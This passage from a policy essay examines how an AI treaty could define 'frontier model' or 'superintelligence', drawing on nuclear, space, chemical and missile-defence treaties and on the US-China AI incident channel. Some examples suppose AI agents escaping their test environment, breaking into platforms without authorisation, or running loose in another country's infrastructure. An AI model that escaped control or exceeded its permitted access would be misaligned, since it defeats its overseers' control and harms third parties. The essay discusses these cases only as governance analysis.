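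A definition clause would remove most of this difficulty, because a treaty can give a word any meaning its parties accept. The draft by Scher and colleagues would mean the same after the renaming. The political difficulty would remain. Trump wrote in November that he was "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence", and his administration could hardly sign a treaty with the prevention of superintelligence in its title. Drafters who want American agreement would do better to avoid the word and describe the systems they mean.

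Kratsios's proposal could also restore a kind of threshold. Section 1 of the order describes the capabilities of frontier systems, so a definition based on them might exclude spam filters. But section 1 refers to technologies that "amplify human ingenuity" and "unlock new forms of creativity". An inspector could not test whether a model does these things, and a dangerous model might not do them.

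### Trigger, purpose or presumption

AGI and superintelligence work worst as triggers, where a duty begins once a system qualifies. Someone has to declare that a system qualifies, and the state with the most advanced model usually has the most to lose from doing so. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft created the opposite incentive, because OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration, but it too needed an outside panel. If the trigger is for a ban, the forbidden system exists before anyone can show that the ban applies. A vague trigger is more tolerable for a light duty, such as holding an urgent meeting.

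A preamble can mention superintelligence without requiring anyone to decide whether a particular model qualifies, and the word can still affect how readers interpret the binding articles. If a developer divided a large training run into ten small ones, a preamble about preventing superintelligence would support adding them together. However, states must agree on the motive. In the preamble drafted by Scher and colleagues, states are "alarmed" that superintelligence would lead to the deaths of all people, whereas Trump dismissed warnings that AI could "kill us all" in his September speech to the General Assembly. A milder preamble about systems that people could not reliably control might attract more signatures and support much the same readings.

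If the treaty uses the term as the conclusion of a presumption, whether it applies depends on facts that inspectors can establish, such as the number of operations in a training run and whether the technical body approved them. Two hostile governments have a reasonable chance of agreeing on those facts. But the conclusion will often be false, so the consequences should allow for error. An unauthorised run just above the limit could justify an immediate order to stop and an inspection. The accused state should have a chance to show what the run was for before anyone uses force, and the run should stay suspended in the meantime.

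Drafters could get most of the effect without mentioning superintelligence, by prohibiting large unauthorised runs and listing the penalties. But they would lose a standard for revising the compute limits. Under the draft, if better algorithms made 10^23 FLOP as dangerous as 10^24 had been, the technical body could lower the limit and cite the treaty's purpose. If the treaty contained only the numbers, the body would have no basis for choosing one limit over another.

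## Treaties that leave their central term undefined

Drafters who cannot agree on what "frontier model" or "superintelligence" means could leave the term undefined. Readers would then fall back on its ordinary meaning, as the Vienna Convention requires. The main treaties on nuclear weapons and outer space date from the 1960s, and neither defines its central term. (Leaving a word undefined is different from choosing one because it has two meanings, though the results can be similar.)

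### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Treaty of Tlatelolco

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 forbids most of its parties to make or acquire nuclear weapons, but none of its eleven articles defines a nuclear weapon (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). Article IX(3) does define a "nuclear-weapon State", the category of state that may keep such weapons, as one that "manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device" before 1 January 1967.

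That date limits the definition to the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. The definition is easy to apply because the explosions were public knowledge, and no state can qualify later by building a bomb. But it no longer covers every state with nuclear weapons. India first exploded a nuclear device in 1974, so it could join the treaty only as a non-nuclear-weapon state and would have to give up its weapons. Moving the date would require the approval of a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states.

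An AI treaty could copy the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) by giving special rights to states whose developers had trained a model above a certain size before a certain date. Inspectors would have little to argue about when deciding which states qualified. But the states that didn't qualify might refuse to join, as India has refused to join the NPT.

The phrase "other nuclear explosive devices" also makes a definition less necessary. In the 1960s, engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions, and a state could have claimed that its bomb was meant for excavation. The NPT forbids non-nuclear-weapon states to make both nuclear weapons and other nuclear explosive devices, so nobody has to decide whether a particular device is a weapon.

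Latin American states had taken the opposite approach in the Treaty of Tlatelolco, opened for signature in 1967. Article 5 defines a nuclear weapon as a device "capable of releasing nuclear energy in an uncontrolled manner" with characteristics "appropriate for use for warlike purposes" (International Atomic Energy Agency, *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America (Tlatelolco Treaty)*). The definition excludes a missile that carries the device if the two can be separated.

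The definition's reference to warlike purposes caused trouble because a device that can dig a harbour can also be used as a weapon. Article 18 allows peaceful explosions with devices "similar to those used in nuclear weapons", as long as they comply with Article 5. Brazil declared that this gave it the right to carry out such explosions. The United States considered the technology for the two kinds of device indistinguishable and read Article 5 as covering both. The treaty therefore left open whether its parties could carry out peaceful nuclear explosions, a question the NPT settled without defining nuclear weapons.

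### Why the NPT could do without a definition

By 1968, governments agreed on what a nuclear weapon was. Five states had exploded them, and nothing else produced a comparable blast. A few devices are harder to classify, such as a "dirty bomb" that scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives, but a state trying to build an arsenal would not rely on those.

IAEA inspectors also track nuclear material, which is easier to look for than a weapon. Article III of the NPT requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, meaning inspection and accounting, on "source or special fissionable material". The IAEA's statute defines this material, which is chiefly uranium and plutonium. Inspectors compare what enters a plant with what leaves and what remains. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly the amount from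 which a state might make a bomb. If that much is missing, the state has to explain where it went, even if nobody has proved that a weapon exists.

The accounting also has a gap. Article III applies to material in "peaceful nuclear activities", and a submarine's reactor is neither peaceful in that sense nor an explosive device. A state may therefore withdraw naval fuel from ordinary safeguards without breaking the ban on weapons. An AI treaty that counted chips only at civilian sites would have a similar but probably much larger gap.

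### How close a state may come

Article II of the NPT forbids non-nuclear-weapon states to "manufacture" nuclear weapons, but no article specifies when manufacture begins. Article IV protects every party's right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes in conformity with Articles I and II.

Suppose a state enriches uranium to 5 per cent for a power station, then to 60 per cent, then to 90. It casts the uranium into metal, machines the parts of a bomb and stores them in separate buildings. On the narrowest reading of "manufacture" in the NPT, the state begins manufacturing a weapon only when technicians assemble the parts, which may be only hours before the weapon is ready. On the broadest reading, the first enrichment plant is a violation, but that leaves very little of the right to peaceful nuclear energy in Article IV. A sensible reading lies somewhere between the two and depends on what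 the work is for. Iran, a party to the treaty, began enriching uranium to 60 per cent in 2021 and maintained that its programme was peaceful. Inspectors could measure the stock, but the NPT sets no enrichment limit against which to judge it.

The dispute is about the meaning of "manufacture", so defining "nuclear weapon" would not have resolved it. The Treaty of Tlatelolco also forbids "manufacture", but its definition of a nuclear weapon, in Article 5, describes only the finished device.

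A treaty that banned the development of superintelligence would have the same gap, with worse consequences. The parts of an unassembled bomb cannot destroy a city, but a model slightly short of superintelligence might already be able to do much of the harm the treaty was meant to prevent. Its developer could keep using it while governments argued about whether development had begun.

### Where outer space begins

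The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory in outer space or to put nuclear weapons in orbit. It does not specify where outer space begins, although states' rights depend on that boundary. A state controls the airspace above its territory and can refuse entry to foreign aircraft, but it has no such right over a satellite.

This caused little difficulty at first because few craft flew near the boundary. Aircraft and balloons stay below about 50 kilometres, while a satellite much below 150 kilometres soon falls back to Earth. Some of the treaty's main duties, such as the ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit, also do not depend on where the boundary lies.

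Suborbital flights, which go up to the edge of space and come down without orbiting, are increasingly using the altitudes between aircraft and satellites. A passenger rocket that reached 105 kilometres would stay in airspace if space began at 110 kilometres, but would briefly enter space if it began at 100. In the second case, a neighbouring state beneath the rocket might lose the right to object.

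States still disagree about whether they need a boundary between airspace and outer space, according to the May 2025 report of a United Nations subcommittee on space law. One delegation proposed a binding limit no higher than 110 kilometres. Others preferred a functional approach, based on what a craft is doing rather than its altitude, and said that the lack of a boundary created no uncertainty about which law applied. Some thought that drawing a boundary would be an unnecessary theoretical exercise and that the result might not suit future technology. The working group on the question was "not ready to take new decisions" and will next meet in 2027.

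The delegations that oppose a boundary between airspace and outer space have a fair case, since space activity has grown for decades without one. But doing without one was easier because the band of altitude where it would fall is almost empty. AI has no similar gap, since the models just below any proposed limit are in daily use and developers release more every month.

### Defining a weapon by its purpose

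The conventions on biological and chemical weapons do define their subject, though neither depends on a complete list of forbidden substances. They define it by purpose, using a technique called the general-purpose criterion. Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to hold biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 counts every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". The exception applies only as long as the types and quantities fit those purposes.

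Chlorine is therefore lawful in a waterworks but becomes a chemical weapon when an army puts it into shells. According to NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, a commentary from India's national authority for the convention, the condition on types and quantities is an objective test that protects against abuse of the test of intent. A laboratory could plausibly claim that it keeps a few grams of nerve agent to test gas masks, but not several tonnes.

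The Chemical Weapons Convention also has three lists, called Schedules, but it uses them to identify which chemicals are subject to declarations and inspections. The text of Article II that Lewik reprints describes the listed precursors as those identified "for the application of verification measures". An unlisted chemical is still a weapon if someone holds it in order to poison people.

The use of a Novichok nerve agent in England tested this arrangement. On 4 March 2018, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury. A second exposure in nearby Amesbury in June killed a woman. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, confirmed the chemical's identity. OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) describes it as "unscheduled". Its use was still unlawful, and Britain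 did not have to wait for an amendment before accusing Russia. Nine days after the Salisbury attack, Britain told the OPCW's Executive Council that Russia was very probably implicated in the use of chemical weapons, which Russia denied.

The amendment took much longer. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed in October 2018 to add two families of chemicals, and Russia submitted a rival proposal (Kelle, *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, 2022). The parties adopted the first proposal and most of the second on 27 November 2019. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020 (OPCW, *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1*, 2019), 27 months after the attack. Listing the chemicals brought them under the convention's strictest declaration and inspection rules (Costanzi Research, *CWC Schedule 1 Amendment*).

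Even then the list was incomplete, although the three states had described their two families broadly enough to cover about 300 billion possible molecules. That estimate, which Kelle gives, doesn't count molecules with ring-shaped side groups. About ten weeks after the change took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another nerve agent of the same general kind. It combined features of the newly listed chemicals and was not on any Schedule, but the purpose test still covered it.

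A treaty can cover an act without anyone being held responsible for it. In October 2021, Britain and 44 other states formally asked Russia to clarify the Navalny case. Russia replied with a long set of documents, which Kelle says did not address their questions. He also notes that officials who are not chemists may struggle to tell whether a substance is on a Schedule, let alone what its owner intends. Customs officers and inspectors need lists, even though no list can cover every poison.

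### Whether a purpose test could work for AI

A treaty could forbid anyone to develop, hold or use AI for large-scale attacks on computer networks, whatever the size of the model. System D would fall under this ban if an attacker held it, despite its small training run. Better algorithms would not make the clause obsolete, and a developer could not escape it by keeping its training compute just below a threshold.

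A purpose-based ban is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which has no single purpose. The chlorine in a waterworks and the chlorine in an artillery shell are separate batches, so each can have its own legal status. But one copy of System C can help a student with an essay and, a second later, help a criminal break into a bank. Its developer could truthfully say it built System C as a general assistant. The ban would then apply to the criminal's use but would not limit the model itself, however dangerous it became.

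There is also no good equivalent of "types and quantities". A state with tonnes of nerve agent has no innocent explanation for them, but one copy of C is enough for almost any purpose, and its developer can make another in minutes. An inspector could instead look at the training data, the tools attached to the model and the number of copies running. This might work for System B. If its developer had trained it specifically on toxins and taught it to get designs past DNA suppliers' screening, it would be hard to describe the project as medical research. C's dangerous skills come from the same training that makes it useful, so similar evidence would be much harder to find.

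The exception for protective purposes would also be far wider than it is for chemicals. Testing gas masks takes very little nerve agent, but a team that defends a power grid may want the strongest attacking model available and need to run it constantly. Every military cyber unit could describe its work as defence, often truthfully.

Finally, a purpose test applies only when someone intends harm. If System E escaped its developer's control, it might do enormous damage that nobody had intended. A treaty meant to address such accidents needs limits that also apply to well-meaning developers.

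The criterion could still serve as a general ban on hostile uses, alongside compute thresholds and capability tests. This would resemble the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose Schedules mainly direct inspectors to substances that the purpose test already governs. The thresholds in an AI treaty, however, would also have to restrict models that nobody plans to misuse.

### UNESCO's description of AI

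UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), adopted in November 2021, gives no single definition of AI because "such a definition would need to change over time, in accordance with technological developments".

The recommendation describes AI rather than defining it. In its description, AI systems can process data "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour", which typically includes reasoning, learning, perception, prediction, planning or control. It also names some methods, covers every stage of a system's life from research to disassembly, and lists the ethical questions that AI raises, from employment to privacy.

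The description would make a poor operative definition. It refers to models and algorithms that produce "a capacity to learn and to perform cognitive tasks", which seems to require learning. But its list of methods includes search and logical reasoning, which programmers can build into software that never learns. Deep Blue, the chess computer, would fit the list of methods without meeting the apparent learning requirement. So would System A, the benefits calculator, in the version with a reasoning engine.

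Leaving AI undefined does no harm in UNESCO's recommendation, because members are asked to apply the text "on a voluntary basis". A government that reads the description of AI narrowly breaks no obligation and gains no advantage over its neighbours. It can also apply the advice on privacy or discrimination to a system without deciding whether that system is AI. UN General Assembly resolution 78/265 on trustworthy AI, also non-binding, does not define AI either.

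UNESCO's reason for not defining AI, that a definition would have to change over time, is weaker for a treaty because drafters can include a procedure for changing the definition. Without a definition, the term's meaning may still change, but each government will decide for itself how and when.

### When a treaty can safely leave a term undefined

The nuclear and space treaties suggest four premises for an argument that a term is safe to leave undefined:

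1. The parties agree on a core of clear cases.
2. Few real cases lie near the edge.
3. The main duties depend on a separate object that inspectors can measure.
4. The parties trust someone to decide the cases that remain.

If all four conditions hold, a definition would add little. A treaty may survive without one of them if the others are strong. For example, states have no body that can impose a boundary for outer space, but until recently they had very few craft to argue about.

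For AI, whether the first premise holds depends on which term the treaty uses. Hardly anyone would deny that System C is AI. "Frontier model" has a less settled core meaning, and "superintelligence" in the research sense has none, since nobody can point to an agreed example.

The second premise fails for all three terms. Even "AI" has an unclear boundary, and Systems B, D and E are hard to classify under the narrower terms. Unlike the dirty bomb, these systems are not rare exceptions. A firm that wanted to avoid the treaty would build something like D.

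Chips and training compute are AI's closest equivalent to plutonium, and they partly satisfy the third premise. But physics limits how far the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb can fall, while algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three a year, on the lower of the two estimates discussed earlier. At that rate, the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms of plutonium would fall to about 300 grams in three years. A developer can also distil a model from someone else's by training on its outputs, and nuclear weapons have no equivalent shortcut.

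The fourth premise is the furthest from being true. No court or international agency can classify American or Chinese models without those governments' consent. The NPT does offer a modest precedent. Article III(2) restricts exports of equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing nuclear material, without defining the phrase. In the 1970s, a group of exporting states called the Zangger Committee drew up a list of the equipment it covered. They did not need every party's agreement because they were deciding only what they would sell. The few states that supply advanced chips and chipmaking machines could interpret an export clause in the same way, but they could not settle whether an American or Chinese laboratory had built a forbidden model.

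A treaty could leave "AI" undefined if its duties applied to chips and to training runs above a stated size. It would still have to define "training run", because that definition would determine who had broken the treaty. A ban on undefined "frontier models" would be much riskier, because each government could interpret the term to exclude its own best model and no one would have the authority to overrule it.

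## Deliberate ambiguity and its costs

Negotiators sometimes choose a phrase because it has two meanings. Diplomats call this constructive ambiguity, a term they associate with Henry Kissinger. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, which he helped negotiate, the United States "acknowledges" that Chinese people on both sides of the Taiwan Strait maintain that there is one China. Beijing could present this as a concession, while Washington could tell Taiwan that it had only noted what others believed. Another well-known example is UN Security Council resolution 242 of 1967, on Israel's withdrawal from occupied territory.

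Deliberate ambiguity can look the same on the page as other kinds of unclear wording. They differ in what the negotiators knew, as these examples from an imaginary AI treaty show.

| Kind of wording | Example | What the negotiators knew |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive ambiguity | A ban on "releasing" a model, which one side takes to mean publishing its files and the other takes to include selling access | Both sides saw both meanings and kept the word |
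| Silence | A ban on releasing "frontier models", with no definition of the term | They may have agreed on the meaning or given up on it |
| Unintended vagueness | A limit on "a training run", written before anyone thought of merging two models | Nobody saw the second meaning |
| Wording to be filled in later | A limit "that the technical body sets each year" | Both sides knew the clause was incomplete and agreed who would complete it |

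The body named in the treaty can settle a dispute over wording of the last kind. Parties that choose constructive ambiguity usually name no body to resolve it, because at least one of them would lose from a ruling.

### What negotiators gain

Suppose the United States will sign an AI treaty only if inspectors can enter military laboratories, and China will sign only if they cannot. The delegations write that inspectors may visit "all relevant facilities". American officials tell Congress that this includes military laboratories, and Chinese officials tell their generals that it does not. Both governments get the rest of the treaty and postpone the dispute until an inspector asks to enter a military laboratory.

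Waiting to resolve an ambiguity can be sensible, because an inspector may never ask about it, or may ask ten years later, when the two governments trust each other more. But a court applying the Vienna Convention would look for one meaning, so both sides are assuming that no court will ever hear the case, which is fairly safe between the United States and China.

### The ABM Treaty and "other physical principles"

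The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in May 1972 to limit defences against long-range missiles. Article II described an ABM system as one "to counter strategic ballistic missiles or their elements in flight trajectory, currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Article V banned the parties from developing, testing or deploying ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land platforms. Agreed Statement D, attached to the treaty, made specific limits on any future systems "based on other physical principles", such as lasers, subject to discussion and agreement between the parties.

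In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defence research programme that included lasers and other weapons in space. In October 1985 his administration claimed that the ABM Treaty allowed it to develop and test such weapons in space, relying on an argument by Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser. Sofaer read "ABM system" in Article V to mean only the three kinds of equipment listed in Article II, which did not include lasers. On this broad reading, only Agreed Statement D applied to lasers, and it restricted only their deployment. Sofaer argued that the parties would not have needed the statement if Article II had already covered lasers.

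The traditional reading gave more weight to the word "currently". The list described what ABM systems consisted of in 1972, while the definition covered anything built to counter strategic missiles. On this reading, Article V prohibited even testing a laser in space. The statement still had a purpose. Article III let each side deploy fixed, land-based defences at a few sites, and without the statement a party might have claimed the right to put lasers there.

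The Soviet Union and Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators, rejected the broad reading. Sofaer replied that the secret negotiating record contained no evidence that the Soviets had accepted a ban on developing future systems. This is therefore a doubtful example of constructive ambiguity. If Smith was right, both sides had meant the same thing and expressed it badly, whereas if Sofaer was right, the Americans had failed to get a ban and accepted wording that hid the failure.

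The Senate objected on constitutional grounds too. Sam Nunn, the Democratic chair of its Armed Services Committee, studied the record and reported in March 1987 that the Nixon administration had presented the traditional reading when it asked the Senate to approve the treaty. He argued that a later president could not replace that reading on his own. Congress used the defence budget to keep tests within the limits of the traditional reading. When the Senate approved a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1988, it added a condition that the United States would interpret that treaty as the president and the Senate had understood it at the time.

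Reagan's administration kept its tests within the traditional reading while insisting that it did not have to. The Clinton administration formally dropped the broad reading in 1993, and the United States left the treaty in 2002. The dispute had earlier hurt the talks at Reykjavik in October 1986. Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev came close to agreeing on very deep cuts in nuclear weapons there, but the talks collapsed over whether work on missile defence had to stay in the laboratory. Better drafting in 1972 might not have saved the talks, since Gorbachev was asking for a stricter limit than many lawyers found in the treaty.

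An AI treaty could easily repeat the mistake. Suppose it defined a covered model as one able to carry out a serious cyberattack, "currently consisting of a neural network trained with more than 10^26 FLOP". The developer of System D, the distilled model, would say that the compute threshold is part of the definition and that D falls below it. A rival government would say that the threshold only describes dangerous models at the time the parties signed. Drafters can prevent this argument by writing either "consisting only of" or "including but not limited to", if the parties can agree on one.

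### What counts as a nuclear explosion

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". It does not define either phrase, although weapons scientists carry out experiments very close to what it forbids. In a subcritical experiment, they use ordinary explosives to compress plutonium, but not enough to start a self-sustaining chain reaction. In a hydronuclear experiment, the reaction sustains itself very briefly and may release no more energy than a kilogram or two of TNT.

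Early in the negotiations, the nuclear powers wanted to allow some small tests. The United States proposed a limit of about four pounds of TNT, and others wanted higher limits. In August 1995 France and the United States supported a ban with no permitted yield, and the remaining nuclear powers later accepted it. Under this zero-yield understanding, the treaty bans every experiment with a self-sustaining chain reaction and allows subcritical ones.

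The understanding rests on the negotiating history and on governments' public statements. American officials told the Senate that they had thought a technical definition unnecessary and likely to cause problems. Their view was reasonable, since a definition would have required rival states to discuss the details of their weapons experiments, and any list of banned methods might have left out a new one. But the omission gave the treaty's opponents an argument. In 2009, some members of a congressional commission complained that without a definition, other countries could carry out low-yield tests that the United States denied itself.

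The accusations have since become more specific:

- In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not keeping to the zero-yield standard.
- In 2020 the State Department said that Russian experiments had produced a nuclear yield, and raised concerns about activity at China's Lop Nur test site.
- In February 2026 a senior State Department official said that China had carried out a test with a nuclear yield on 22 June 2020 and had tried to hide it.

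Russia and China denied the charges. After the last one, the organisation that runs the treaty's monitoring network said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the time. A small test could still have gone undetected, because the network can reliably detect only explosions above the equivalent of about 500 tonnes of TNT.

A definition would have solved only part of this problem. All five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT have publicly endorsed a ban on tests of any yield, so the dispute is mostly about what happened in certain test tunnels. No treaty wording can make a tiny explosion detectable from abroad. Without a definition, however, an accused state can deny the experiment or, if the evidence becomes too strong, admit it and deny that it was an "explosion". The treaty provides for on-site inspections, but it has not entered into force. The United States and China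 have never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

The accusations have affected policy. In October 2025 President Trump cited other countries' testing programmes and called for American nuclear tests "on an equal basis". His energy secretary then said the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosion, so the word "test" had two meanings within one government.

A limit on AI training would have the same two weaknesses. An operator could hide a training run, or could admit that its chips had been running for three months but describe the work as testing.

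### The US–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents without publicly defining an incident. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet as saying the two countries would "establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's list of results, published in English in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses nearly the same words but has "AI" in place of "SI", the American name for the technology. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the fact sheet does not explain what would count as an incident. It is also unclear what each side would tell the other, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super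 intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

Officials have described something narrower in other settings. Before the summit, the United States proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security, Stan reports. In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he had earlier named uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups as threats the talks could address. The published sentences about the channel contain neither the word "serious" nor any reference to national security.

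Outside experts have different events in mind. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The table applies three of these tests to two real events and two invented ones.

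| Event | Unauthorised access in either country | Serious physical or economic harm | Accident during AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models break into Hugging Face, an American AI platform, during a safety exercise | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| An OpenAI agent breaches an Australian government health data portal | No, since Australia is a third country | Doubtful | Depends on what the agent was doing |
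| An American AI agent accidentally shuts down a Chinese hospital | Yes | Yes | Only if it happened during research |
| System E, the unreleased model, escapes its test environment, and staff stop it before it leaves the building | No | No | Yes |

The last event may be the most important for the other government to hear about, because it would be a warning that a similar model could escape. It is also the one a company would most want to keep quiet. Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

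The November meetings added more general language. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Trump told NBC afterwards that they favoured some minimum safeguards but had not discussed what the minimum would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The Chinese government's account of the meeting also included a promise of more cooperation on AI. Washington had not published its own account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared.

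The next day, Bessent announced an understanding on military AI and described it in two ways in a single interview, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said that people should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Suppose an officer orders an attack by a hundred drones, and software on each drone picks its target. The second version allows this because a person launched the operation, but the first seems to forbid it unless giving the order counts as being involved in every later decision. Bessent was speaking on television and may not have chosen his words as a drafter would. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, as of 28 November,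 neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

None of this proves that the two governments left "incident" open on purpose. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, reports that they held a first round of talks in September, planned to work out further details by the end of the year and set the next round for 27 November. On that account, "incident" is closer to a term they mean to define later. Public statements also do not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

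For now the vagueness does little harm, because the published text does not oblige anyone to use the channel. If an official is unsure whether something is an incident and calls anyway, the worst result is an unnecessary call. The vagueness would matter more in a crisis. Suppose Chinese engineers found an American-built agent inside a power company's network and no message had come from Washington. They could not tell whether the Americans were unaware of it, did not consider it an incident, or had sent it themselves. If both sides had promised to report any agent loose in the other's infrastructure, the engineers could at least rule out the possibility that the Americans knew but did not consider it an incident.

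### An illustrative model

A simple calculation shows when ambiguity is worth accepting. All the numbers here are invented for illustration. Failure to agree is worth 0, and a treaty that works is worth 100. The parties have a 30 per cent chance of agreeing on a precise text, which makes trying for one worth 0.3 × 100 = 30. They have an 80 per cent chance of agreeing on an ambiguous text, but a dispute over its meaning would destroy 70 of the 100. If d is the chance of a dispute, trying for the ambiguous text is worth:

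0.8 × (100 − 70d)

With a 50 per cent chance of a dispute, this comes to 52, compared with 30 for the precise text. With a 95 per cent chance, it falls to about 27. On these numbers, ambiguity is the better choice unless the chance of a dispute exceeds about 89 per cent.

The size of the loss matters as much as its probability. If the ambiguous phrase were in a preamble and a dispute reduced the treaty's value by only 10, the ambiguous text would be worth 72 even if a dispute were certain. But a dispute can leave the parties worse off than having no treaty, for example if one state attacked another's data centre because of a contested reading of the text. If that possibility raised the average loss to 150, the ambiguous text would be worth only 20 at a 50 per cent chance of a dispute.

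The model is biased toward the precise text in two ways. It assumes that nobody ever disputes the precise text, and it counts a dispute over the ambiguous text as equally bad whether it arises after two years or twenty.

### Why fast technology shortens the delay

Constructive ambiguity postpones a dispute until someone does something that the two readings of the text treat differently. The dispute over missile defence took thirteen years to emerge, because in 1972 nobody could build a laser that would stop a missile. In AI, such cases arise much sooner. Within four months of the proposal to count only pre-training compute, OpenAI's o1 had undermined it.

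In the model, the precise text becomes the better choice once the cumulative chance of a dispute reaches 89 per cent. This takes about 21 years if the yearly chance is 10 per cent, and a little over three years if it is 50 per cent.

Parties may also be too slow to repair the wording once a dispute begins. The ABM Treaty did not specify what made a ballistic missile "strategic", which became a problem when both sides wanted defences against shorter-range missiles. From 1993 to 1997, American and Russian negotiators worked out a boundary based partly on the speed and range of the target missiles used in tests, but the agreement never took effect. Four years is a long time for AI because, on the lower estimate of algorithmic progress, the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 81 in that time.

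### Whether an agreement can settle its own terms

The main objection to this pessimism is that a vague agreement may build the trust its parties need to make it precise. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, doubts that the relationship can support much more than the September results, but he told a panel covered by VOA that dialogue could still build confidence and help both governments understand the risks. If he is right, insisting on a definition of "incident" in September might have prevented the two governments from agreeing on any channel.

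The ABM Treaty offers some support. It created a Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet officials discussed compliance. The treaty forbade either side to test ordinary air-defence equipment "in an ABM mode" but did not explain the phrase. In 1978 the commission agreed on what it covered. The officials had a specific question to settle and met regularly in private. By contrast, the commission could do little about the 1985 dispute, which involved a programme to which the president had publicly committed himself.

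The objection also has a strong effect in the model. If talks had an even chance of settling the meaning before a dispute arose, a 95 per cent chance of a dispute would fall to 47.5 per cent, and the value of the ambiguous text would rise from 27 to about 53. But this depends on both sides wanting to settle the meaning. A government that benefits from the ambiguity, as the state with the leading AI laboratory often would, has little reason to do so.

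### Where ambiguity is cheap and where it is costly

Statements of principle can be quite ambiguous without causing problems. Two governments can both promise to keep AI "under human control" while disagreeing about what control involves, because such a principle does not determine whether anyone may train a particular model. Titles can be even more ambiguous, as the dialogue with two names shows. A preamble needs slightly more care, since readers may use it to interpret the binding articles.

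Ambiguous wording works badly in a ban. If two states read a phrase differently, the one with the looser reading continues the activity, and the other must either accept a disadvantage or do the same. Both may then be developing what they thought they had banned, and each can show that the other started it.

Governments have to decide quickly whether a duty applies, often while the facts are still unclear. They could keep some flexibility by agreeing on a short list of events they must always report and leaving the rest to each government's judgement. For the incident channel, the list might start with an AI agent that its operator can no longer stop and that has reached a computer in the other country. The governments could add to the list after each incident, when they would have an actual case to discuss.

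Ambiguity about verification is probably the most harmful kind. If a treaty sets a vague limit but gives inspectors clear rights of access, they can at least establish what happened, and governments can then argue about whether it was allowed. If the access rights are also vague, inspectors may be kept outside a data centre while two governments argue about what "all relevant facilities" means, which gives the operator time to delete its records.

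## Disputes over definitions as a way to delay

Demanding exact definitions can keep treaty negotiations from starting, even though vague wording can help states reach an agreement. In a forum that decides by consensus, any party can block a decision. A state that does not want a treaty can avoid the criticism of openly opposing it by saying that it has an open mind but cannot negotiate until everyone agrees on what the treaty would cover. If it then rejects each proposed definition as too broad, too narrow or premature, the talks can run for years without addressing what the treaty would require.

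The definition a government can accept depends on the duty attached to it. A state might accept a very broad definition of "frontier model" if it only had to report such models, but insist on a narrow one if the treaty banned them. If it has to agree on a definition before anyone has proposed a duty, it will tend to prepare for the harshest duty. Even governments that sincerely want a treaty can therefore get stuck on definitions.

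### Signs of stalling

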